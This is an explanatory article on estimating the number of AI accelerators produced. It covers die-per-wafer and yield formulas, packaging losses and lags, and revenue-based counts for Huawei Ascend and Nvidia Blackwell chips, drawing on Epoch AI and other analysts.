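# Estimating AI chip supply from observable fab output

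## How an AI accelerator is made and which steps can be observed

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplication and addition done in parallel on a huge scale. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and B300, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascends. The number of accelerators in existence limits how much AI development can go on at once, but nobody publishes that number. Designers such as Nvidia report revenue, foundries (companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs) report wafer sales, and memory makers report some of their memory sales. Analysts and governments infer the count from these figures and from sales of chipmaking machines, satellite images and dismantled chips.

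Estimating AI chip supply from fab output might work because only a few companies can do each difficult step in making an accelerator, and most of them publish accounts. The estimates go wrong mainly because each piece of evidence comes from a different stage of production and measures a different quantity.

### From blank wafer to working die

Production begins when a blank silicon wafer, a disc 300 mm across, enters a fab (a chip factory). The industry calls this a wafer start. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a circuit pattern onto it (lithography), etch away the material that the film leaves uncovered, and deposit a new layer. They repeat this cycle dozens of times with different patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers. According to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, semiconductors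 take 12 weeks to manufacture on average, complicated ones can take more than six months, and final assembly and test take another 4 to 8 weeks.

Nvidia owns no fabs. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia names TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) and Samsung among the foundries it uses. For the leading accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the foundry that matters is TSMC. The research institute Epoch AI, in the methodology of its dataset on AI chip components, assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below. (It allows 85% to 95%, since the analysts' usual figure of 90% may include older 7 nm lines. The nanometre figures are names for generations of process, and smaller means newer.)

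This step can be observed in several ways. A fab is an enormous building, its toolmakers report their sales, and TSMC reports its wafer revenue by process generation every quarter, which an analyst can divide by a price per wafer to estimate how many wafers it sold. But most of those wafers are not used for AI, so knowing that a fab is running full tells an analyst little about how many accelerators are being made. Epoch estimates that the four designers used only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, and that Apple alone probably took more 3 nm wafers than all four together.

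After the wafer is fabricated, technicians test it electrically and saw it into dies, which are rectangles of processed silicon. Epoch allows one to four weeks for this. Some dies fail, and the share that work (the die yield) is among the most important unknowns in any estimate, but outsiders can barely observe it. Chip designers' public accounts include the working dies only as part of "work in process", a dollar total that combines many products.

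### Packaging, memory and the rack

The logic die in an AI accelerator does the computing and needs fast access to data, which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides. HBM consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the logic die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. All three publish accounts, but they do not consistently separate HBM from other memory.

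TSMC joins the logic dies and HBM stacks with a process called CoWoS, which places them together on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon carrying thousands of wires too fine for a circuit board. A single die can reach only about 850 mm², and the interposer gets around this limit by connecting multiple dies, so Nvidia's Blackwell generation puts two large logic dies in one package with eight stacks of HBM. The complete package is the accelerator. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks, and a package that fails also wastes the good dies and memory inside it.

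TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so outsiders rely on analysts' estimates. Packaging is still a much more specific signal of AI chip production than wafers are. By Epoch's figures, the four designers accounted for roughly 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 and about 90% of the HBM market by value. Packaging shortages can also delay production. SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction*, an article from the chip-equipment industry's trade body, describes semi-finished wafers piling up because of CoWoS bottlenecks. In such a quarter, good dies leave the fab but don't become accelerators until later.

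More suppliers are involved after packaging. Nvidia lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. Accelerators go onto boards, boards into servers, and servers into racks. The most common Blackwell rack, the NVL72, holds 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. Outsiders can track this stage using the designer's revenue and the customs records of the countries the goods pass through, but customs categories are broad and do not separate accelerators from other processors and computers. The buyer may also be based in a different place from the end customer. In a note to its accounts, Nvidia attributes 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan to end customers in the United States and Europe. Similarly, the company that pays TSMC may not be the one the chip is made for. Broadcom, for example, places the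 manufacturing orders for Google's TPUs.

Taking apart a finished chip can show who made its components. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C, cited in Epoch AI's 2026 report on the company, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The data centres where chips are later installed are large and visible from the air. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an early account of Epoch's method, bases much of its Trainium count on two Amazon campuses. Together they hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, a figure drawn from satellite analysis and Amazon's statements.

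China has its own smaller supply chain, with SMIC as the leading foundry and CXMT as the main memory maker now expanding into HBM. Outsiders can observe less of it. For example, Epoch estimates the number of Nvidia chips from the company's reported revenue, but relies on other analysts' estimates for Huawei's past output.

### The manufacturing lag

The manufacturing lag is the number of weeks between the use of an input and the sale of the finished accelerator. Epoch's components model assumes these values:

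| Input | Lag before sale | Range | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer | 10 weeks | 8–14 weeks | the fab completes the wafer |
| CoWoS | 8 weeks | 6–10 weeks | the chip enters the packaging line |
| HBM | 8 weeks | 8–16 weeks | the chip enters the packaging line |

The ten weeks for logic exclude time in the fab. They begin when the fab finishes the wafer, because Epoch compares them with TSMC's wafer revenue, which reflects wafers shipped. If Nvidia sells an accelerator on 30 June, these figures imply that TSMC completed its logic wafer around 21 April and began packaging it around 5 May. If the fab needed ECIA's average of 12 weeks, the blank wafer went in at the end of January, five months before the sale. A leading-edge chip may well need longer in the fab.

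Chips sold in the first ten weeks of a 13-week quarter came from wafers that the fab completed in the quarter before. Assuming sales are even across the quarter, Epoch therefore assigns 10/13 (77%) of logic demand to the previous quarter and the rest to the quarter of sale. The same reasoning would give 8/13 (62%) for CoWoS and HBM, but Epoch uses two-thirds.

Ignoring the lag between wafer completion and sale makes chips appear to be missing whenever the industry is growing. Suppose a designer sells 1.0 million accelerators in one quarter and 1.2 million in the next. The fab completes wafers for about 1.15 million of them in the first quarter (3/13 of the first figure plus 10/13 of the second). An analyst who compares that output with the same quarter's sales will find a gap of about 150,000 accelerators, even if none were hidden. Estimates based on different inputs can also differ. As Epoch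 AI notes in the guide to its components data, a Blackwell chip still waiting for packaging at the end of a quarter has used logic wafer but no CoWoS capacity or HBM.

### What counts as one chip

People use "chip" to mean either a die or a package, and the two counts can differ by a factor of two. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs (Nvidia's word for its accelerators) outside China through October 2025. He was counting dies, so Epoch AI treats the figure as 3 million packages in the methodology of its sales dataset. Nvidia has switched conventions. It announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, after the number of dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, after the number of packages.

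Estimating chip counts from card and server prices can give too high a number, because those prices also cover other parts. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put a Blackwell NVL72 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, including networking, ordinary processors and many other components. Huang had quoted $30,000 to $40,000 for the accelerator alone. Dividing $3.3 million by $35,000 gives 94 accelerators, but the rack contains 72.

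"Production" can also refer to several different quantities. Capacity is the number of wafers a fab could start in a month. Actual starts may be lower, and output comes weeks later, minus the dies that fail. Shipments can lag far behind output. Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which had used wafers, memory and packaging but had not appeared in sales. Installed stock lags behind shipments because a delivered chip may have to wait for a building or for power. Epoch's sales dataset is meant to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, and it does not subtract chips that owners have since retired.

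Some estimates may disagree because they count different chips. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascends, while You and colleagues estimated about 800,000. They suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, which would exclude those with TSMC dies or imported HBM.

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so nearly all of fiscal 2026 fell in calendar 2025. The second quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 26 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Data-centre revenue that quarter was 117% higher than a year earlier, so at present growth rates, assigning a figure to the wrong year makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two. Epoch converts fiscal quarters into calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each period, which is slightly inaccurate when sales are rising.

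### H100-equivalents

Adding up packages treats a B300 and an Ascend as the same thing. To compare computing power, analysts convert to H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's sales dataset defines the measure by peak 8-bit operations:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

"Dense" means that the count excludes operations the chip skips because a value is zero. A seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many dense operations per second as an H100, so a million of these TPUs equal about 2.3 million H100e. A million Trainium2 chips equal about two-thirds of a million H100e.

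Epoch's Huawei report describes its basis differently, as total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers. A footnote gives a more specific method, which is to divide a chip's 8-bit throughput by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. For the Ascend 910C, which does not natively support the 8-bit floating-point format, the method is to divide 16-bit throughput by the H100's 989 trillion. The two descriptions usually give the same result, because halving the bit width tends to double the speed (1,979 × 8 and 989 × 16 are both about 15,830). The results differ for a chip whose speed does not double, so an H100e figure needs its conversion basis stated.

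The choice between packages and H100e matters far more than the choice of basis. Epoch's median projection for 2026 has Huawei making 1.5 million accelerators to Nvidia's 5.9 million, about a quarter as many. In H100e, the projection is 880,000 to 23 million, or less than 4%. The H100e figures compare specifications on paper and leave out memory, networking and software. Epoch thinks Huawei is well behind in software.

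### How precise an estimate has to be

An investor mostly wants to know early whether one company's revenue will grow next quarter. Nvidia's total revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters of fiscal 2027. An estimate that was consistently 20% too low would still have shown that growth. Timing is harder to get right, and a one-month error in the estimated lag can spoil a forecast even if its annual total is correct.

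Export-control officials care more about levels. Their policy probably depends on whether Huawei can make 200,000 accelerators a year or 800,000, but an extra 50,000 on top of 800,000 probably wouldn't change it. Some of their questions, though, are about allocation and can't be answered from a total. IFP, a think tank in Washington, points out that the Commerce Department's rule on chip exports to China gives no method for judging whether a sale diverts supply from American customers. Under IFP's own test, a diversion occurs if Chinese orders use up stock that US customers would otherwise have bought, or capacity that would have produced comparable or better chips for them. Applying the capacity part of the test requires knowing what a particular packaging slot would have made instead.

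Verifying a treaty is much more demanding, because the verifier must estimate how many chips are missing from the declared total. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the chips in Epoch's sales dataset came to more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. One percent of that is 150,000, not far below the 180,000 that You and colleagues estimate for Huawei's entire output in 2024. In most of the dataset's intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million H100e in 2026, so the same percentage error will leave room for more undeclared chips each year.

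## Converting wafer output into accelerator counts

Turning a wafer count into an accelerator count takes four steps: work out how many dies fit on a wafer, remove the ones that fail, divide by the number of dies in each package, and remove the packages that fail. A finished chip gives an outsider what the first and third steps need. The two failure rates are trade secrets, and most of the error comes from them. (Wafer counts come from company accounts or equipment shipments, and they have errors of their own.)

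### The formulas

Engineers call the number of whole dies on a wafer, working or not, the gross dies per wafer. A common approximation is:

gross dies = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term, subtracted to account for incomplete dies around the rim, is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die. Engineers use several versions of this formula. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (De Vries, 2005) compares them with exact counts and gives coefficients that make them accurate enough for different die areas and shapes.

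The formula above gives slightly too many dies, because fabs can't use the outermost few millimetres of a wafer and need narrow gaps between dies for the saw. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, allowed for a 3 mm rim and 0.1 mm gaps and got 120 dies of 456 mm² from a wafer, compared with 124 from the formula.

The simplest model of die yield is:

Y = e^(−AD)

D is the defect density, the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The model assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die. A die with twice the area has twice as many defects on average, so its yield is the square of the smaller die's yield. If the smaller die yields 60%, the larger one yields 36%.

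Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched for the same number of defects. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips that combine several dies, therefore uses Y = (1 + AD/c)^(−c), where a low c means heavy clustering and a very high c approaches the simple model. Choosing D is harder than choosing a formula. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, uses 0.005 defects per mm² in most of its studies. With that value, the simple model gives a 665 mm² die a yield below 4%, far worse than anyone reports for AI chips. It is better to calculate D from a reported yield for the same process.

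Putting the steps together gives:

accelerators = wafers × packages per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

"Packages per wafer" here means gross dies divided by the number of dies in each package. To find how many wafers a known number of accelerators used, run it backwards:

wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Epoch AI uses this backward form to estimate how much of TSMC's wafer output each chip designer consumed.

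Die yield appears only once in these formulas, even when a package holds two dies, because manufacturers test dies before packaging them. If they paired untested dies at a 35% yield, only 12% of the pairs would work. This is one reason *Chiplet Actuary* rejects simple multiplication of yields for multi-die packages. Some defective dies still pass the test. If 2% of the dies that pass are defective, about 4% of two-die packages will fail for that reason alone. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) accounts for these dies and then multiplies by two bonding yields, one for bonding the dies to the interposer and one for bonding the interposer to the substrate beneath it.

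### Huawei's Ascend 910C

Huawei's earlier 910B has one compute die, and the 910C has two of the same die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* gives the die's size as 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or 665.61 mm², based on photographs by an enthusiast who posts as Kurnalsalts. The formula gives 106.2 − 25.8, or about 80 gross dies per wafer, which is enough for 40 packages if every die works.

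Nobody outside Huawei and SMIC knows how many dies on each wafer work. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the think tank CSIS, cites industry sources who put the yield at about 20%, or 16 good dies per wafer. The Financial Times had reported nearly 40%, a figure Tsai and Li repeat in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, adding that Huawei was aiming for 60%. An analyst at Mizuho Securities estimated about 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). These figures all date from the first half of 2025, so SMIC has had more than a year to improve.

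The table below uses yields of 20%, 35% and 50%, and CSIS's figure of 20,000 wafers a month for SMIC's 7 nm production. It also uses an estimate from CSIS's sources that roughly 75% of 910Cs survive packaging.

| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | 910Cs per wafer before packaging loss | 910Cs a year before packaging loss | 910Cs a year at 75% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 8 | 1.9 million | 1.4 million |
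| 35% | 28 | 14 | 3.4 million | 2.5 million |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 4.8 million | 3.6 million |

SMIC also makes phone processors on its 7 nm process, so these figures are upper limits for that number of wafers, not estimates of what Huawei actually made. Making a million finished 910Cs takes about 167,000 wafers at a 20% die yield and 67,000 at 50%. Over a year, that is about 14,000 wafers a month at the lower yield and fewer than 6,000 at the higher one. An outsider might mistake this difference in yield for a difference in the size of the fab.

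### Dies with faulty cores

The reports of 20% and 40% may both be right if they use different definitions of a working die. An AI chip contains many copies of the same computing core, so a defect in one core need not ruin the whole die. The manufacturer can switch off the bad core and sell the chip as a lower-grade model.

CSET found at least four models of the 910B, with 20 to 25 active cores, while the original Ascend 910 had 30 to 32. It suggested that either the 910B die had 32 cores and SMIC's yields were too low to activate them all, or Huawei had designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more dies from each wafer. Die photographs appear to show 25 cores on a die almost 50% larger than the original, which doesn't fit either explanation well. Salvaging partly defective dies therefore probably explains the range from 25 cores down to 20, but not the drop from 32. CSET also believes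 that Huawei cut its top 910B model from 25 active cores to 24. If the die has 25, that change allowed Huawei to sell dies with one defective core as its top model.

The effect on yield can be large. Suppose that 20% of dies have no defects and, for illustration, that cores cover half of the die. Under the simple yield model, about 36% of dies would have at least 24 working cores and no defects elsewhere. Requiring only 20 working cores would raise that share to about 45%. CSIS suggests that the Financial Times's sources may have counted degraded dies as good ones, which under these assumptions could account for the whole gap.

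An estimator who uses the 20% figure therefore counts only full-grade chips and misses any lower-grade ones that Huawei sells. There may not be many, since CSIS reports that customers have little interest in degraded Huawei chips. Salvage also makes chip counts a worse guide to computing power, because a lower-grade chip still counts as one accelerator. By CSET's figures, the 910B4 can do 280 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 400 trillion for the best 910B, and it appears to have half the memory.

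### How the Ascend 950 changes the conversion

For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei replaced the two dies of about 665 mm² with two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was yield, because Huawei could no longer rely on dies from TSMC and large dies are costly on SMIC's less mature process.

A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², compared with 80 of the larger ones. A 35% yield on the 910C's die implies 0.16 defects per cm², and at that density a 400 mm² die has a yield of 53%. Packages per wafer therefore rise from 14 to 38, a factor of 2.7. Fitting more dies on the wafer contributes a factor of 1.8, and the better yield contributes a factor of 1.5.

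| 910C die yield | Implied defects per cm² | Ascend 950 die yield | Ascend 950s per wafer before packaging loss | Ratio to 910Cs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 38% | 27 | 3.4 |
| 35% | 0.16 | 53% | 38 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 66% | 47 | 2.4 |

Applying the 910C's figure of 14 packages per wafer to the Ascend 950 would undercount 950s by almost two-thirds. Epoch expects Huawei to make both designs in 2026, so no single conversion factor works for the year.

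The real gain is probably smaller than 2.7 times. The simple model attributes every failure to random defects, but some failures have causes that affect small dies just as often. Under that model, a phone processor of about 100 mm² should have a yield of 79% at 0.24 defects per cm², but CSIS puts the yield of SMIC's phone chips at 50–70%. If a fixed share of dies fails regardless of size, shrinking the die prevents fewer failures. Epoch also places the 950 on a newer SMIC process than the one Tsai and Li give for the 910C, and new processes usually start with more defects. Using a clustered model instead of the simple one matters less. With c set at 3, the gain at a 35% yield is 2.6 times.

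The new package also needs two input/output dies alongside its two compute dies, according to the technical notes in *Ascend 910*. A shortage or failure of either input/output die would hold back the whole accelerator.

Computing power per wafer rises much less than the number of packages between the 910C and the Ascend 950. TechNode reports that the 910C performs 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 0.81 H100e on Epoch's basis. The Ascend 950 provides about 0.51 H100e at 8 bits. With 2.7 times as many packages, a wafer of Ascend 950s therefore provides about 1.7 times the H100e of a wafer of 910Cs.

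### Checking a claim about "millions" of dies

The same arithmetic can catch mistakes in published estimates. In the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million 910C dies, so even a perfect yield would not produce two million. At yields of 20% to 50%, they would produce 320,000 to 800,000 good dies a month.

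Making two million good dies a month at a 35% yield would take about 71,000 wafers, but the article's own conservative estimate of SMIC's entire capacity at 7 nm and below was 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. The claim also fails with smaller dies, because getting two million good 400 mm² dies from 20,000 wafers would require a 70% yield.

"Per month" is probably a slip for "per year". At 20,000 wafers a month, output would be 3.9 million to 9.6 million good dies a year, which matches "millions". The annual reading also fits the article's forecast that SMIC would make a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, which would need only about 2.5 million dies. Elsewhere, Patel and colleagues say that SMIC could make "tens of millions" of dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Ascend. This is possible but generous, because 45,000 wafers a month would produce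 8.7 million to 21.7 million good dies a year over the same range of yields.

### Nvidia's B200

The B200, an accelerator in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has two dies of about 800 mm² each. The formula gives 65 gross dies per wafer, enough for just over 32 packages if every die works. In its breakdown of the chip's manufacturing cost, Epoch AI estimates a die yield of 40% to 70%, with 60% most likely, and a packaging yield of 65% to 95%. A 60% die yield leaves enough working dies for about 19 packages per wafer. At an 80% packaging yield, the middle of the range, about 16 of those packages work, so a million finished B200s need roughly 64,000 wafers.

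Epoch's cost figures provide a rough check on the first part of this conversion. Epoch prices a wafer at $17,000, which comes to about $870 of logic silicon per package at 19.4 packages per wafer. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the figure at $900. The two calculations share their inputs, so their agreement confirms the method but not the yield.

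A 60% yield on an 800 mm² die implies about 0.06 defects per cm². That is a quarter of the density implied by a 20% yield at SMIC, and well below the density implied by 50%. A yield percentage means little without the die size, because a fab with a far worse process can report a similar yield on a much smaller die.

Packaging matters more for the B200 than you would expect from its share of the cost. Epoch estimates that the dies and memory lost in failed packages add about $1,000 (range $420 to $1,700) to the cost of each good chip. Packaging yields were low early in Blackwell production and later improved. If packaging yield rose from 65% to 95%, the same wafers would produce 46% more accelerators. Using one conversion factor for the whole production run would therefore overstate early output and understate later output.

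### Which inputs matter most

The simplest way to rank the inputs is to vary each one across its plausible range while holding the others fixed. For each input, the table shows the highest resulting accelerator count divided by the lowest. The packaging range for the 910C, ten percentage points either side of CSIS's 75%, is an assumption. The lower figures for gross dies allow for an unusable 3 mm rim, as Epoch's components model does.

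| Input | 910C range | Highest ÷ lowest | B200 range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 20–50% | 2.5 | 40–70% | 1.75 |
| Packaging yield | 65–85% | 1.3 | 65–95% | 1.5 |
| Gross dies per wafer | 77–80 | 1.04 | 62–65 | 1.05 |

Die yield is the largest source of uncertainty for both chips, and the geometry adds little. But the table assumes that the estimator knows which chip is on the wafer. If SMIC's Ascend wafers could be for either the 910B, which uses one die, or the 910C, which uses two, the count could be off by a factor of two before packaging is considered. For Huawei, learning the product mix may improve the estimate as much as a better yield figure would.

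Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, gives the B200 a range of 8.4 to 21.5 packages per wafer (with gross dies fixed at 65). That range is too wide to be a fair summary, because both yields are unlikely to be at their worst, or at their best, at the same time. A Monte Carlo simulation addresses this by drawing a random value from each uncertain input's probability distribution, calculating the result, and repeating the process thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results form the uncertainty interval. Epoch AI uses 10,000 draws for its components data.

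Combining Epoch's distribution for the B200's die yield with a uniform distribution of packaging yields from 65% to 95% gives a median of 14.6 packages per wafer and a 90% interval of 11.0 to 18.5. The median is below 16 because Epoch's die-yield range extends further below 60% than above it. Across the 90% interval, a million B200s would need 54,000 to 91,000 wafers.

Sampling also changes the ranking slightly. Extreme die yields are rare in Epoch's distribution, which peaks at 60%, so die yield and packaging yield add almost the same amount of uncertainty to the B200 count. For the 910C, die yield still accounts for more than four-fifths of the variance if the die-yield distribution peaks at 35% and every packaging yield in the assumed range is equally likely.

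The width of the interval depends on how the inputs are correlated. The B200 calculation draws the two yields independently, but both may improve as production matures. If they were perfectly correlated, the 90% interval would widen to between 9.8 and 20.0 packages per wafer. Errors can also be correlated across months. Random monthly errors partly cancel in an annual total, but an error in the die yield estimate probably recurs every month, so adding up the months doesn't reduce the percentage error.

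## Estimating output from company accounts

The formulas for converting wafers into accelerators start from a wafer count, which an estimator can derive from TSMC's revenue. Estimators can also start from what Nvidia and other designers earned from finished chips, which avoids having to estimate die yields. Both methods divide revenue by a unit price. Companies publish their revenue but rarely their prices, so most of the error comes from the prices.

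### From foundry revenue to wafers

For each of TSMC's processes, the estimate is:

wafers = revenue from the process ÷ average price per wafer

Epoch AI puts TSMC's 3 nm revenue at $8.01 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. At Epoch's median price of $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. Its price range of $17,000 to $22,000 implies between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers.

SemiAnalysis has its own estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments. The last column of the table shows the average price that would make those estimates consistent with TSMC's revenue.

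| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Wafers at $20,000 | SemiAnalysis's count | Price implied by SemiAnalysis's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Epoch's counts are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. Epoch suggests this may be because it assumes a fixed price, while the actual average changes as customers buy different versions of the 3 nm process on different terms. If SemiAnalysis's counts are right, the average price was above $20,000 all year and above the top of Epoch's range in two quarters.

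TSMC publishes each process's revenue as a percentage of its wafer revenue, but it is easy to mistakenly apply these percentages to total revenue, which also includes other income, such as packaging and mask-making. TSMC (2025) reported total revenue of $33.10 billion for the third quarter of 2025, with 3 nm at 23% of wafer revenue. Multiplying the two gives $7.6 billion for 3 nm, about 15% more than Epoch's figure of $6.64 billion. Epoch's figure implies that wafers brought in about 87% of TSMC's revenue that quarter.

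Applying the same 87% wafer share of revenue to 2026 gives a rough count. For the second quarter, TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $40.20 billion and put 3 nm at 30% of wafer revenue. At $20,000 per wafer, that is about 525,000 wafers. For the third quarter, Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* gives revenue of $46.72 billion, and Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) gives a 3 nm share of 33%. That is about 670,000 wafers, twice as many as a year earlier. The count would be too high if TSMC has raised its prices since 2025, or if packaging now brings in a larger share of its revenue. The count excludes the newer 2 nm process, which makes up 8% of wafer revenue and is also missing from Epoch's price list.

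Mixing currencies can also cause errors. TSMC's third-quarter revenue grew by 50.9% in New Taiwan dollars but by 41.2% in US dollars. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) pairs the US dollar total with growth of about 51%, and using that rate to calculate the previous year's third-quarter revenue would give a figure more than $2 billion too low.

Hardwareluxx also reports that TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers that quarter across all its processes, which works out to an average of about $9,100 per wafer. Dividing 3 nm revenue by that average would more than double the wafer count, because wafers made on older processes are much cheaper.

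### Why wafer revenue says little about AI

Because most advanced wafers are not used for AI, even a perfect wafer count would set only a loose limit on AI output. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use processes in TSMC's 5 nm family, from which TSMC earned $10.08 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. At Epoch's median price of $17,500 per wafer, that revenue corresponds to 576,000 wafers. If each wafer yielded about 16 finished B200s, those wafers would be enough for 9 million accelerators in one quarter, several times as many as Nvidia had sold since Blackwell's launch.

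Subtracting phone and computer chips from the total does not give a reliable estimate of AI chip output, because the remainder is too small compared with the errors. If the four largest US designers used a tenth of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025, as Epoch estimates, they used about 96,000 per quarter. Uncertainty about the price of 3 nm wafers alone creates a range of 107,000 wafers in the fourth-quarter estimate. TSMC also publishes its revenue by type of customer product, but its "high-performance computing" category, which made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, includes more than AI.

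The tenth is itself uncertain. On another page about the same components, Epoch AI puts the four designers' share at about 12%. That page assumes that the fab makes the logic dies 16 weeks before the accelerators ship, where Epoch's methodology assumes 10. It therefore compares the chips of 2025 with wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, when TSMC was producing less. Its total supply is 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers, but the methodology's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to about 3.8 million. The two shares imply similar AI consumption, about 400,000 wafers and 380,000, so most of the gap comes from the choice of period. (The two pages also treat unfinished inventory differently.)

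TSMC's accounts are therefore better for ruling out impossible claims than for counting accelerators. Revenue that comes mostly from accelerators is a better starting point for a count.

### From Nvidia's revenue to chips

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into networking and "compute", which includes its accelerators. Epoch AI converts compute revenue into chips like this:

chips of one model = compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share of sales ÷ average price

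The hardware share excludes software and cloud services, and Epoch sets it at 95% to 99%. The chip model's share comes mostly from remarks by Nvidia's executives when presenting results. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At Epoch's price of $33,000 to $42,000 per Blackwell chip for that period, this revenue corresponds to 260,000 to 330,000 accelerators.

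The price must be Nvidia's compute revenue per chip, which is higher than the price of a bare chip because Nvidia also sells servers. Epoch cites one estimate that a server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. But other companies assemble most of the servers, and some of the extra parts count as networking revenue. Epoch therefore widens its price ranges and slightly raises some of them.

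Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave outsiders a rare chance to test the model. He disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell chips the company had shipped outside China through October 2025:

| Generation | Epoch's model | Nvidia's statement | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 7.5% too high |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% too low |

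The table converts Huang's 6 million Blackwell dies into 3 million packages. A reader who missed the conversion would mistakenly conclude that the model's estimate covered fewer than half of the Blackwells.

The model did fairly well, but its success with Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, the roughly $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue that Epoch allocates to Hopper would have implied 5 million chips. Epoch raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's disclosure, so its estimate partly depends on the figures used to check it.

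The Blackwell shortfall is harder to explain. Rounding can't account for it, because 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million, not 6 million. Epoch suggests it may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. But at Epoch's prices, moving the revenue from 300,000 surplus Hoppers would add only about 220,000 Blackwells, roughly half of the shortfall. Explaining the rest would require Blackwells to have sold for about 8% less than Epoch assumes. That is plausible, since Epoch prices every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, and standalone chips cost less.

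The near-perfect total could also mislead. The two errors cancel in a count of chips, but they would not cancel in H100-equivalents, because a Blackwell is far more powerful than a Hopper.

### Nvidia's more recent quarters

Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. If compute made up 80% to 85% of that, as Epoch says it has in recent years, compute revenue was $86 billion to $91 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), nearly $20 billion came from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. If the rest of the compute revenue came from B300s at Epoch's 2025 price of $38,000 to $49,000, Nvidia sold between 1.35 million and 1.9 million of them. This estimate is rough because the Rubin figure may include networking equipment and the mix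 of other products is unclear.

Revenue will probably become a worse guide to chip output over the next year. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour existing orders, and plans new prices in fiscal 2028. If prices rise by 10% and an estimator keeps using the old ones, the chip count will be 10% too high. Nvidia also expects its CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. Epoch includes CPUs in compute revenue, so a model that treats nearly all of that revenue as accelerator sales will overcount accelerators.

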